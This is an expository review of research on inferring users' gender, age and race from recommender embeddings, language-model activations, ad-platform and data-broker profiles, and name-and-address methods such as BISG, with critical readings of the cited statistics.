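*Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* found that the user vectors learned by MultVAE, a variational autoencoder, contain information about gender. A probe predicted gender from them with a balanced accuracy of 0.71 on MovieLens and 0.72 on data from 19,972 users of the music service Last.fm. Plain accuracy was 69% and 70%, lower than the 72% and 78% achieved by always answering "male". Anyone who looked only at plain accuracy would have concluded that the vectors held no gender information.

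### Adversarial removal

The same paper tries to remove gender by training the recommender against an adversary, a small network whose only task is to guess the user's gender from z. The resulting model is called Adv-MultVAE. Each training step works as follows:

1. The encoder turns a user's history into z.
2. The decoder reconstructs the history from z, and the program computes the recommendation loss, which grows with the errors.
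3. The adversary guesses the user's gender from z, and the program computes its loss too.
4. The adversary's weights change in the direction that lowers its loss, so it gets better at reading gender.
5. The encoder's weights change in the direction that lowers the recommendation loss and raises the adversary's loss.

A "gradient reversal layer" between z and the adversary makes this possible in a single pass. It leaves z unchanged on the way to the adversary, but on the way back it multiplies the adversary's correction by −λ. In matrix factorisation, where the user vector p itself is the thing to adjust, the update is:

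p ← p − α (∂L_rec/∂p − λ ∂L_adv/∂p)

Here α is the step size, L_rec and L_adv are the two losses, and λ sets the weight given to removing gender information. Setting λ = 0 gives an ordinary recommender, and a negative λ would make gender easier to infer from the user representations.

After training, the researchers froze the model and trained a new probe on its vectors. The table shows their results. They measured recommendation quality with NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the items a user chose appear near the top of the list.

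| Data | Recommender | Balanced accuracy of gender probe | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | MultVAE, best epoch | 0.707 | 0.621 |
| | MultVAE, last epoch | 0.693 | 0.591 |
| | Adv-MultVAE | 0.572 | 0.593 |
| Last.fm | MultVAE, best epoch | 0.717 | 0.211 |
| | MultVAE, last epoch | 0.717 | 0.206 |
| | Adv-MultVAE | 0.609 | 0.206 |

Removal cut the probe's advantage over chance by about two thirds on MovieLens, but only by half on Last.fm. NDCG was 4.5% lower than the best ordinary model's on MovieLens and 2.4% lower on Last.fm. The researchers attribute this loss mainly to the length of training. Recommendations were best early in training, but the gender information declined only late, and an ordinary model trained for equally long did no better than Adv-MultVAE. A company that used removal would still get worse recommendations, because without it the company could stop training early.

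### Why a fresh probe finds what the adversary missed

On MovieLens, the adversary's balanced accuracy fell close to 0.5 as λ increased, but probes trained afterwards always scored higher. During training, the encoder is updated against the adversary's current state, so it can lower the adversary's accuracy by moving the information about gender to a part of the vector that the adversary doesn't yet use. Once the vectors stop changing, a new probe can be trained for long enough to detect that information.

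The probe may also detect patterns that the adversary cannot. Suppose the first two entries of the vector have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men. Each entry is positive equally often in both groups, so a logistic regression gives both a weight of zero, but a rule that compares the two signs would label everybody correctly.

Elazar and Goldberg demonstrated the problem with text in 2018. According to *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, which Elazar co-wrote, their adversary could no longer identify demographic groups, but other classifiers still could. The recommender study therefore tested several new classifiers on its own vectors, including support vector machines, random forests and gradient boosting. With vectors of ten numbers and λ = 1, the best classifier identified gender with 71.8% accuracy, compared with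 71.7% for always guessing "male". For age, none of them beat a constant guess.

That result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the study reports plain accuracy. Men outnumber women by 2.5 to 1 in these data, so a classifier trained to maximise accuracy will label a user female only if the vector raises the odds of that by a factor of more than 2.5. If the vectors contain only weaker signs of gender, the classifier labels every user male and scores 71.7%. This can hide a real leak, as it did with the undefended autoencoder, whose vectors revealed gender only when the test used balanced accuracy.

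The removal also reduced recommendation accuracy more than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives the result for λ = 0.1, where the share of users whose last film appeared in the top ten fell from 3.05% to 2.88%. But the tests with fresh classifiers used λ = 1, which lowered the share by a fifth, to 2.43%.

Stronger removal can make gender and age easier to predict. With vectors of 50 numbers and λ = 1, the probe's accuracy rose to 86% for gender and 70% for age, compared with 78% and 45% without removal. The researchers suspect that the learning rate was too high. This could have raised accuracy because the update rule pushes women's vectors toward the region the adversary classifies as male, and men's toward the region it classifies as female. If the push is too strong, the groups swap places and end up at least as far apart as before.

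### Removing gender and age together

Removing gender from a user representation does not by itself remove age. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* gives the autoencoder one adversary per attribute, each with its own coefficient λ, and adds up their losses. One adversary predicts gender as a category, and the other predicts age as a number. The researchers tried 36 combinations of the two λ values on MovieLens and on a sample of 8,663 Last.fm users.

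On MovieLens, removing only gender cut the probe's balanced accuracy for gender from 0.70 to 0.59 but left its error for age almost unchanged. Removing only age raised the age error and left the gender accuracy almost unchanged. With adversaries for both attributes, the setting that removed age best also cut gender accuracy to 0.59, and NDCG fell from 0.627 to 0.611. The paper gives the age error as a percentage of a scaled range. If that range is the 60 years it mentions, the average error rose from 8.7 to 10.3 years. The paper doesn't report the error from guessing the same age for everyone, so we can't tell how much information about age is left.

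Gender removal worked better on Last.fm, where the joint model reduced the probe's score to 0.53. The age error hardly changed, going from 4.3% to 4.4%, probably because there was little age information to remove. The researchers think that musical taste on Last.fm is less closely related to users' declared age.

### Matching whole distributions

Feng and colleagues designed their defence, RAID, to make the distributions of women's and men's vectors equal without using an adversary. If the distributions were identical, no classifier could tell the vectors apart better than chance. RAID measures the difference between the distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is based on the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other.

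The recommender first learns in the usual way, because the vectors mean little at the start. After that, the program periodically computes a central distribution that lies close to all groups, and closest to the largest ones, so that fewer users have to move far. A penalty keeps this distribution spread out, since squeezing all users into one spot would also destroy the information about their tastes. Each training step then lowers the recommendation loss and pulls every group towards the centre.

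Feng and colleagues tested RAID on three kinds of recommender. DMF is based on matrix factorisation, NCF on a neural network, and LightGCN on a graph that links users to items. They also adapted adversarial training to each. The table gives the balanced accuracy of a newly trained gender probe on MovieLens and on a larger Last.fm dataset with 130,046 users.

| Data | Recommender | No defence | Adversarial training | RAID |
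|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | DMF | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| | NCF | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| | LightGCN | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Last.fm-360K | DMF | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| | NCF | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| | LightGCN | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

On Last.fm, adversarial training made protected attributes easier to read in two cases, and in one of them gender became almost perfectly readable. RAID reduced readability to chance in every case except LightGCN on Last.fm, where a probe could still read a good part of the gender information and age remained readable at 0.48 with three groups. The paper's statement that RAID reduces attackers to guessing is therefore too general. Equal distributions would guarantee that result, but training aims for equality and may only bring the distributions closer.

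On MovieLens, RAID also protected gender against eight classifiers that were not neural networks, including decision trees, nearest neighbours and gradient boosting. None scored above 0.53. A support vector machine scored 0.41, which isn't better protection than 0.50 because anyone who noticed could reverse its predictions. Averaged over all tests, RAID lowered NDCG by 6%, compared with 15% for adversarial training.

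All of these methods require data on users' gender or age during training. A company without data on its users' race can't use them to remove race from its user vectors unless it first infers race and accepts the errors in that inference.

### What recommendation lists give away

Outsiders can see a user's recommendation list more easily than the user's vector. Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022), in *Gender In Gender Out*, tested whether a list of 50 recommendations is enough to infer gender. They trained recommenders on two MovieLens datasets and one from Last.fm, then used logistic regression to predict gender from the lists alone.

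Without gender as an input to the recommender, the macro F1 was 0.49, 0.50 and 0.49. Always guessing the larger group would have scored 0.42, 0.42 and 0.37, and Slokom and colleagues conclude that the lists contain a weak but consistent signal. However, that baseline is too easy to beat, because it gets an F1 of zero for the smaller group, which lowers the average. The classifier did no better than guessing at random in proportion to the number of men and women, which would give each group an F1 equal to its share and therefore a macro F1 of 0.50.

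When Slokom and colleagues gave the recommender each user's gender as an extra input, the scores rose to 0.53, 0.50 and 0.51. The 0.53 may reflect a real signal, but that dataset has only 845 users, and scores varied by up to 0.03 between test rounds. The study therefore doesn't establish that these recommenders' lists reveal gender, but it doesn't rule it out, because two of the three datasets had fewer than 850 users and a stronger classifier might find more signal.

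### User attributes in the activations of language models

A chatbot built on a language model doesn't have to store a vector for each user, but every layer of its network computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of one) in a conversation. The activations at the last token depend on the whole conversation so far, and researchers can probe them as they would a recommender's vectors.

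In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested for user attributes inside Llama-2-Chat, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They lacked real conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations, with instructions such as "make sure the conversation reflects the user's gender". To each conversation they added the start of a sentence, "I think the gender of this user is", and trained linear probes on the 5,120 activations at its last token. On held-out conversations, the probes were 98% accurate for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status. They took this as evidence that the model has an internal "user model".

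The text of a conversation may already reveal the user's attributes. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe's score with a floor, the score that a simple classifier reaches on the input alone. For the Llama-2 probes, he trained a classifier on counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters in the same conversations, without using any language model.

| Attribute | Probe on activations | Classifier on text alone |
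|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Every probe's score lies within the 95% confidence interval for the text classifier's score. Chen and colleagues had argued that the probes were probably not just picking up the raw text, because accuracy rose in deeper layers. But deeper layers may only arrange the information in the text so that a linear probe can extract it more easily.

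The text classifier partly learned the style of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to 88% for age and 76% for gender. He concludes that Llama-2 may have a user model, but that the probe scores can't establish this. The conversations were designed to make the attribute visible in the text, so a probe could hardly outscore the text classifier even if the model represented its user perfectly.

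Garg's analysis of another set of probes gives an example of stronger evidence. Researchers had trained the probes on comparisons between numbers to tell true statements from false ones, then tested them on statements about Spanish translations. The probes were right 97% of the time, while a classifier trained on the wording was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. A similar test for gender would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal gender.

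The accuracy floor set by the original ratings matters more for claims about what a model has learned on its own than for privacy. Someone who steals a recommender's user vectors but not the ratings can still infer gender from the vectors, even if the ratings would have revealed it just as well.

Probes do much worse on real conversations. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used 34,532 English conversations from two datasets whose participants had reported their own age, gender, ethnicity and other attributes. They trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and tested each probe only on people who weren't in its training data, so it couldn't succeed by recognising someone's style. Most probes did better than guessing in some of the later layers, but the best macro F1 was about 0.4 with all categories and about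 0.7 with two groups of equal size. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict. Gender and English proficiency were the only attributes for which a much larger model, asked directly, did better than always guessing the most common category.

Neplenbroek and colleagues contrast this with Neplenbroek's 2025 research on stereotypes, in which models readily associated users with a group when the conversation contained stereotypical cues. Most real conversations contain few such cues. Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested one conversation at a time, whereas the ChatGPT histories in Zaman and Garimella's study covered everything a person had asked.

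Chen and colleagues also tested their probes with 19 people, who chatted with Llama-2 while a dashboard displayed the probes' estimates of how the model represented them. After six turns, the display was right 78% of the time, averaged over age, gender and education. A dashboard that showed "adult", "college" and "female" to everyone would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 had a university degree, at least 17 were adults under 65, and 11 were women. Over all turns, the display was more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%).

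### Whether the model uses the attribute

To show that a model uses an attribute rather than just encoding it, researchers have to change the attribute's representation inside the model, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the output changes.

Chen and colleagues added a vector to the activations in ten layers of Llama-2 while it wrote its answer. The vector pointed from one group to another according to a probe, for example from "female" to "male". For each attribute, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated two answers to each by pushing in opposite directions. GPT-4 then had to match the answers to the groups. It was correct for 93% of the questions on gender, 97% on socioeconomic status, and 100% on age and education. Guessing would give 50%. In one case, the model mentioned both direct and connecting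 flights to Hawaii before the intervention, but said there were no direct flights after a push towards low socioeconomic status.

The vectors that worked best for changing the model's answers came from a second set of probes, trained on the end of the user's message without the added sentence. These probes were slightly less accurate at reading the attributes (91% to 96%) than the original probes, which succeeded in changing the answers to only 80% of the questions on gender. How accurately a probe reads an attribute is therefore a poor guide to how much its vector influences the model.

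The experiment is good evidence that Llama-2 can adapt its answers to such a direction. It doesn't measure how much the model does so in ordinary conversation, because the researchers used a strong push and chose questions likely to produce different answers. The 19 participants provided some more natural evidence. One man received suggestions for dresses while the dashboard displayed him as female, and Chen and colleagues saw several cases where a wrong reading matched the model's behaviour. These cases are consistent with the model using the attribute, but the same words in the conversation could have caused both the reading and the answer.

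Adversarial removal could serve as a similar intervention for recommenders. If removing gender from the vectors changed the recommendation lists, that would be evidence that the ranking had relied on it. The studies of removal report only the overall accuracy of the recommendations. Adv-MultVAE was as accurate as an ordinary model trained for as long, which suggests that accuracy didn't depend much on the gender information that was removed. The lists may still have changed, since different lists can be equally accurate.

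### Whether the use harms anyone

Evidence of harm has to come from outcomes, such as worse advice, fewer job ads or an unwanted disclosure. Whether a difference counts as harm also depends on what people want. The man who received suggestions for dresses would have welcomed an answer based on his actual gender. Three other participants said answers became more detailed when they set the dashboard to "male". That difference is easier to call a harm to women, but three people's impressions only justify measuring it.

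To measure outcomes directly, Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salaries, state benefits, medical care, legal rights and politics to the end of the real conversations, 50 on each subject, and compared three models' answers across groups. Where the differences in recommended salary were statistically significant, the two groups furthest apart differed by $360 on average and by $571 at most, while recommendations in individual conversations differed by up to $20,000. On the other subjects, the largest gap between groups was 4.9 percentage points, or about 2.5 questions out of 50.

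The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's group did. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel, and lower ones after conversations about budgets or looking for work. Younger users talked about looking for work more often, which helps explain why the models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. A group can therefore receive different advice even if the model contains no usable information about who belongs to it, so a probe that performs at chance doesn't show that a system treats groups alike.

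However, topics explain less than the paper's title suggests. Adding them to the statistical models reduced the influence of demographic attributes by a median of only 14%. With Gemma, two people from the same group who had discussed the same topic still received salary recommendations that differed by $1,494 on average. The average difference rose to $1,678 when the topics differed, but only to $1,508 when the groups differed. Most of the variation therefore came from other features of the conversation.

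Removing an attribute from the vectors doesn't guarantee equal outcomes either. If women's and men's vectors had the same distribution, a recommender would show both groups the same mix of items, but that mix might suit one group better than the other. The studies of Adv-MultVAE and RAID don't report recommendation quality separately for women and men, so they can't show whether removal worsens recommendations more for one group.

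A model can pose a privacy risk even if it doesn't use the attribute, because someone else who obtains the vectors and the gender of some of the users can train a probe to infer gender for the others. Feng and colleagues found that labels for 40% of the users were enough for effective inference on undefended vectors. Whether this harms anyone depends on who has access to the vectors and what they do with the result.

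## Checks of deployed profiles against people's own answers

To check whether a company's profiles of people are correct, researchers compare the age, gender or interests it has assigned to them with what the same people say about themselves. Probes don't show this. The comparison tests the finished product, including whatever data, cut-offs and editing rules the company uses. Outsiders can't see these, so they can seldom tell why a particular label is wrong.

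Companies often assign a person no label at all, so a check measures both coverage, which is the share of people who have a label, and accuracy among those people. If a company labels 80% of people and 90% of those labels are correct, 72% of everyone has a correct label. Published results sometimes give the share of everyone who is correctly labeled (72% in this example) and sometimes the accuracy among labeled people (90%).

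### Google's labels for its own users

Google's Ad Settings page used to show people the gender and age range Google had assigned to them. For *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings* (2018), Tschantz, Egelman and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, to state their age and gender and paste in the contents of that page. The paper dates the survey to October 2014 in one place and to 2016 in another. Of the 481 people with usable answers, 397 were logged in to a Google account. The page gave two values for each attribute, one based on Google's own services and one on its advertising network across the web.

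| Label, for logged-in users | Right | Wrong | No label | Right among those labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Google services | 66% | 5% | 29% | 93% |
| Gender, across the web | 74% | 8% | 18% | 90% |
| Age, Google services | 67% | 9% | 24% | 88% |
| Age, across the web | 65% | 16% | 18% | 80% |

Reitinger, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time*, summarise this survey as finding that age and gender were never more than about 75% accurate. That is correct if missing labels count as failures, but Google rarely showed a wrong label. It was much less informative about the 84 people who were logged out, showing a gender for about a quarter of them and an age for about a fifth. Half of those ages were wrong.

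Reitinger and colleagues ran their own check in late 2022. For a week, a browser extension fetched the Ads Settings page of 158 Americans after every fifth web page they visited. Google had the right gender for 145 of 152 people (95%) and the right age range for 129 of 145 (89%). They describe this accuracy as much higher than the earlier result, but most of the difference comes from counting only people Google had labelled. The new sample also favoured Google, because the extension could read a profile only if the person was signed in and had personalised ads turned on. Of the 223 people who completed the study, 42 had no profile data.

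Accuracy was 72% for people aged 18 to 24 and at least 91% in every older bracket. All eight people mislabelled in the youngest bracket were labelled too old, but this means little because there is no younger adult bracket. The four mislabelled people aged 25 to 34 were also labelled too old, and the four aged 35 to 54 were labelled too young. The wrong labels were therefore closer to the middle of the range, as expected if the system guesses common ages when its evidence is weak, but sixteen errors are too few to establish this.

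In the earlier survey, Google's age label was least accurate for the oldest users. It was right for seven of the 20 logged-in people aged 55 to 64 and one of the nine aged 65 or over. Tschantz and colleagues looked for differences between groups in the first 289 responses and tested them on the other 192, but confirmed none.

Neither study measures inference alone, because people with an account may have told Google their age and gender, and the page then shows their own answer. What the page shows may also differ from what Google uses to choose ads. Reitinger and colleagues inferred interests from the web pages participants visited. On average, 9% of the inferred interests were on sensitive topics, compared with 3% of the interests Google displayed. Google may avoid making inferences about sensitive topics, or it may make them and leave them off the page.

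### Audience segments from data brokers

Data brokers collect records from many websites and other sources, then sell them to advertisers, often as segments such as "males 25–35". Many segments are lists of cookies, small files that let a site recognise a browser. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, matched brokers' cookies to members of a survey panel who had stated their age, gender and interests. They computed each segment's hit rate, the share of people in it who fit the label. One minus the hit rate is the false discovery rate.

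The table compares each hit rate with the group's share of the population, which is the hit rate an advertiser would get by choosing people at random.

| Segment | Average hit rate | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 42.3% | 50% |
| Men aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |
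| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |

On average, then, a user whom a broker labelled male was less likely to be a man than a user picked at random, if the panel matched the population shares in the table. Those shares come from published statistics about internet users and Australians, and the panel may have had a different composition. The 14 brokers' hit rates ranged from 25.7% to 62.7%. Random labels would be right as often as the group occurs in the panel, so hit rates as low as 26% suggest that men were a minority of the panel members matched to these cookies. If men made up 40% of them, the average broker did slightly better than chance.

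Two brokers each placed about 33,000 people in the 35–44 age segment, which is nearly the whole panel if it had 35,000 members, as reported in Tucker (2023), *Algorithmic exclusion*. Both had a hit rate of 20.7%, which must be close to that age group's real share of the panel. The brokers' average hit rate of 32% is still better than the 21% expected from choosing people at random, but by less than the paper calculates from a share of 18%.

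The results for interests look much better, partly because the labels are broad. Anyone who played a sport, followed one, attended events or wanted to read about sports counted as "sports interested". The population shares came from other surveys, which may have defined interest more narrowly.

Shared devices explain some of the errors on gender, because a cookie identifies a browser that several people may use. The average hit rate for men was 51.4% in households without children and 37.2% in households with them. If a broker is right about the gender of a laptop's main user 90% of the time, but in 40% of cases a housemate of the other gender answers the survey, the measured accuracy will be only 58%. The broker's profile may describe one user well, but an advertiser can't know who is using the device.

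Ad-buying platforms did better than the brokers' lists alone. In early 2016, Neumann and colleagues asked six platforms to show a charity's ad to Australian men aged 25 to 54, and let the platforms choose the data and websites. On average, 59% of the ads reached the requested group, ranging from 40% to 72%. But this test used reference labels from Nielsen, which combines its own panel with data from Facebook, so the gap between 59% and the brokers' 24.4% may be partly due to the different reference labels.

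Tucker reports that the 14 brokers had a gender prediction for between 346 and 14,342 of the 35,000 panel members (1% to 41%), and 12 of them covered less than 7%. The 2019 paper lists the same counts under the label "male", so coverage may be higher when women are included.

Coverage can be much higher for brokers that start from names, addresses and purchases, but their labels aren't necessarily accurate. Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Offline Data Brokers*, found that more than 90% of American Facebook accounts were linked to broker data. They also used targeted ads to show 183 volunteers the attributes brokers had assigned them, and the volunteers judged at least 40% of the attributes "not at all accurate".

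### Income, education and "data deserts"

In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024) ran five field tests with 15 brokers to see which people the brokers profile wrongly or not at all. People who had higher incomes or lived in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and their profiles were more likely to be correct. Occupation, race, gender and living arrangements often mattered too, but their effects varied between countries and between online and offline data. According to Neumann and Tucker's slides on the paper, brokers also profiled better-educated people and home-owners more accurately, especially on demographic attributes.

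Brokers' characteristics, including how they build profiles, explained almost none of the variation in accuracy, though they helped explain who had a profile. Tucker said in a talk, reported by Klein in *MIT professor sheds light on how data deserts, inaccuracy, and inequality skew digital profiles*, that a broker's prices, size and location were also unrelated to accuracy. An advertiser or auditor therefore can't solve the problem of inaccurate profiles by paying for a better supplier.

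Neumann and his co-authors link these differences to the size of a person's digital footprint, which depends on how much time they spend online and how many devices they own. People with low incomes leave fewer records, and the researchers call this a "data desert".

In a related study, *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage* (2022), three of the co-authors, Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński, measured the gaps for one large broker, Experian. They took 35,720 registered voters from North Carolina's public records, with 8,930 in each of four groups and the same mix of ages in each. They sent the names and addresses to Experian, bought the birth years it had on file, and counted an age as correct if it was within a year of the voter record.

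| Group | Correct age | Wrong age | No match | Correct among those matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64% | 17% | 18% | 79% |
| Black | 59% | 20% | 21% | 75% |
| Asian | 55% | 23% | 22% | 71% |
| Hispanic | 51% | 23% | 27% | 69% |

The white, Black and Asian groups exclude Hispanic people. Differences in coverage and accuracy combined to leave half of the Hispanic voters without a correct age on file, compared with about a third of the white voters. The gap was wider when local poverty was also considered. Experian had the correct age for 67% of white voters in the least poor postal areas and 45% of Hispanic voters in the poorest. Age made an even larger difference, with Experian correct for 32% of Hispanic voters under 26 and 65% of those over 54.

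Some of the difference between groups remained after adjusting for neighbourhood poverty. Kaplan and colleagues used a person's age, gender, race and local poverty rate in a logistic regression to predict whether Experian lacked a correct record for them. For a white man of average age in an area with average poverty, the risk was 40%. The coefficient for being Hispanic was 0.60, which they interpret as an 83% increase in risk. In a logistic regression, however, that figure applies to the odds. The odds rise from 0.67 to 1.22, so the risk rises from 40% to 55%. This increase is still large, but less than half of what they report.

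These results probably understate the problem among all adults, since brokers likely have more trouble finding people who are not registered to vote. They also concern a fact that brokers mostly look up, whereas the cookie-based segments are guessed from browsing. Experian's failures often came from not linking a name and address on one list to the same person on another.

### Why some groups get worse profiles

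Tucker separates two ways in which a prediction can fail, using the standard equation

Y = Xβ + ε

Y is what the company wants to know, such as a person's age. X is the data about that person, β is the set of weights the company has learned from other people, and ε is the remaining error. If X is nearly empty, even perfect weights produce no useful prediction. The prediction will be wrong if the weights come from people unlike this person, even when X contains plenty of data.

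Records with little data are a problem with X. Tucker argues that many activities that leave data, such as paying online or working at a computer, depend on money. Some blue-collar workers can't use a phone at work.

A person's records can also be plentiful but scattered, and to combine them a broker needs a key that identifies the same person in each, such as a name, address, email address or phone number. Poor households in America often change address, sometimes moving into shelters or short-term housing. About 35 million American phone numbers pass to new owners each year, and a recycled number can merge two people's profiles. Tucker also recounts that researchers who studied mortgage lending found more misspelled names and missing addresses in the records of loans to Black borrowers, which made those records harder to match. She calls this evidence anecdotal.

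Tucker suspects that scattered records reduce accuracy more than sparse ones do. Wealth, education and home ownership predicted the accuracy of demographic labels better than the accuracy of interests, whereas a lack of browsing data should harm predictions of interests most. The argument is plausible, but hit rates for interests in the 2019 tests were between 73% and 87%, which leaves less room for differences between rich and poor people.

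A training sample that leaves people out distorts β. A company can learn weights only from people whose age or gender it knows, and those who state their age may behave differently from those who don't. Even weights that are right on average will fail for someone whose behaviour is unusual for their group, and more data about that person only makes the system more confident in the wrong answer. That may be why Llama identified none of the users over 45 in the ChatGPT histories discussed earlier. Brokers' methods explain almost none of the variation in accuracy, which suggests that X is the larger problem in their industry, unless all the brokers share the same faults in β.

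Members of small groups are more likely to be misclassified even when the evidence about everyone is equally good, because a group's low base rate can outweigh cues that someone belongs to it, as in the earlier example of the ten liked pages. A program that always picks the most likely answer minimises total errors by concentrating them in the smaller group.

Finally, the list of possible labels may not include the right one. In 2022, Google's profiles gave the correct gender for 98% of women, 98% of men and none of the four non-binary participants. More data or better weights could not have corrected the non-binary participants' profiles, because Google had no non-binary label.

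Whether a poor profile harms someone depends on how it is used. Tucker (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, proposes that regulators treat a system's inability to make any prediction about a person as a harm on a par with bias. This makes sense for credit or job applications, where someone can lose an opportunity because a record is missing. But her earlier paper described cases, such as government surveillance, where being hard to profile protects people. She notes that unusual naming practices and a lack of fixed addresses saved many Roma and Sinti from the Nazis.

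### Whose answer counts as true

All of these checks treat one source as correct, but the sources measure different things. Self-reports record how people describe themselves, official records show what someone once told or proved to an authority, and an observer's judgement shows how a person appears to others. The three usually agree on age but may differ on race or gender. The best source depends on the question. If a landlord turns people away because of how they look, an observer's judgement is closer to the cause of the discrimination. Self-reports are better for a platform that wants to know how users who identify as Black fare.

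The categories overlap in practice. Kaplan and colleagues relied on an official register, but voters had supplied the information in it themselves, under threat of prosecution for false statements. The threat makes the register more reliable for age than an ordinary survey, but people still can't report a category that the form doesn't offer.

Some attributes have no reliable answer to check a profile against. Pew Research Center (2018) compared commercial voter files, which parties and pollsters buy, with the answers of its own survey panel. It considered household income perhaps the hardest attribute to assess, because people may not know their household's total for the previous year and often decline to answer. A mismatch might therefore be an error in either the file or the survey.

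Education was easier to check, but many entries were missing. One file left 57% of the people it matched unclassified. It correctly identified at least six in ten of the college graduates it did classify. If it left graduates unclassified as often as everyone else, it may have identified only about a quarter of all the graduates it matched.

When gender labels are binary, they are wrong for every non-binary person, but this has little effect on overall accuracy. In the 2022 check of Google, 4 of the 152 participants with a gender label were non-binary, so binary labels could have been correct for at most 97%. Google's labels were correct for 95%, and those four people accounted for more than half of the seven errors. The earlier survey by Tschantz and colleagues counts only women and men, so its figures exclude such errors.

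Refusals to answer can affect these checks more than wrong answers do. Suppose 70% of the people in a sample disclose their age and a company's label is right for 90% of them. The accuracy for the whole sample could be anywhere from 63% to 93%, depending on how many of the other 30% are labelled correctly. The people who refuse may well be harder to profile, as with the browser settings discussed earlier.

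### Age prediction in ChatGPT and on YouTube

OpenAI introduced age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026, using the signals described earlier. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* groups it with YouTube's system because both apply machine learning to how people use the service.

According to OpenAI, a new age prediction can move a ChatGPT account that someone has long used as an adult into the version for teenagers. The user then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, but can keep using the teenage version without doing so. Adults who want to leave it send a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. After verification, OpenAI stops predicting the person's age.

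Neither OpenAI's launch statement nor its help page gives an error rate, overall or for any group, and Biometric Update gives none for YouTube. ChatGPT reportedly classed 12% of minors as adults, but that figure comes from the press and is not broken down by gender, race, language or country.

The causes of unequal accuracy among brokers' profiles could also affect age prediction. Google's ad profiles usually gave no label to people with little recorded activity. OpenAI, however, defaults to the teenage protections when unsure, so an adult with a new or little-used account may lose access to some content. The same could happen to an adult whose behaviour is unusual for their age, such as a teacher who spends the evening asking about homework and may look like a pupil.

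OpenAI also can't measure accuracy well with the data that the system produces. The system uses stated age as one of its signals, so checking its predictions against stated ages would be partly circular. Verified ages are more reliable, but they come mainly from adults who object to being labelled under 18. If 300 of 1,000 accounts labelled under 18 belong to adults, and 60 of those adults verify their age, the company will confirm errors in 6% of the accounts when the true error rate is 30%. It will learn even less about minors labelled as adults, because they have no reason to object.

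Outsiders could run a better check with the method that Tschantz and colleagues used on Google. ChatGPT's settings show users whether their account counts as under 18 or as 18 and over. Researchers could recruit adults, as well as teenagers who have parental consent, confirm their ages from documents, and ask them to copy down what the settings page shows. They would need to exclude people who have already verified their age with ChatGPT, because the age group shown for those accounts no longer depends on a prediction.

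## Race and gender inferred from names and addresses

Outside auditors rarely have the likes, searches or browsing histories that behavioural classifiers need. Names and addresses are easier to get, because banks and health insurers hold them for every customer and researchers can obtain American voter lists that include both. Six Southern states (Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina) record the race that voters report when they register. Researchers can hide that entry, predict it from the name and address, and count the errors across tens of millions of people.

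The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Elliott, Morrison and colleagues (2009) developed it in *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity* for health plans that wanted to find disparities in care but didn't know their members' race. It has since spread to lending, voting rights cases and social media. According to *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023), American regulators relied partly on BISG to reach a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally Financial, and Meta has built a version into its ad system.

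### Combining a surname with a place

BISG uses two sets of census tables. The first gives the racial make-up of every surname that at least 100 Americans have. The second counts the residents of each area by race, where an area may be a county, a census tract or a single block. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the rules of probability give the chance of belonging to race r:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r, s) / P(g | s)

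The denominator is the same for every race, so its only job is to make the probabilities add up to one. The difficulty is P(g | r, s), the share of people of race r with surname s who live in area g. The census doesn't publish it. BISG uses P(g | r) instead, the share of all people of race r who live there:

P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r)

Suppose 50% of people with a certain surname are Black, 45% are white and 5% belong to other groups. Someone with this surname lives in an area that is home to four times as large a share of all Black Americans as of white Americans or of everyone else. Multiplying the surname percentages by area weights of 4, 1 and 1 gives 2.00, 0.45 and 0.05. Dividing each by their sum, 2.50, gives an 80% probability that the person is Black, 18% that they are white and 2% that they belong to another group.

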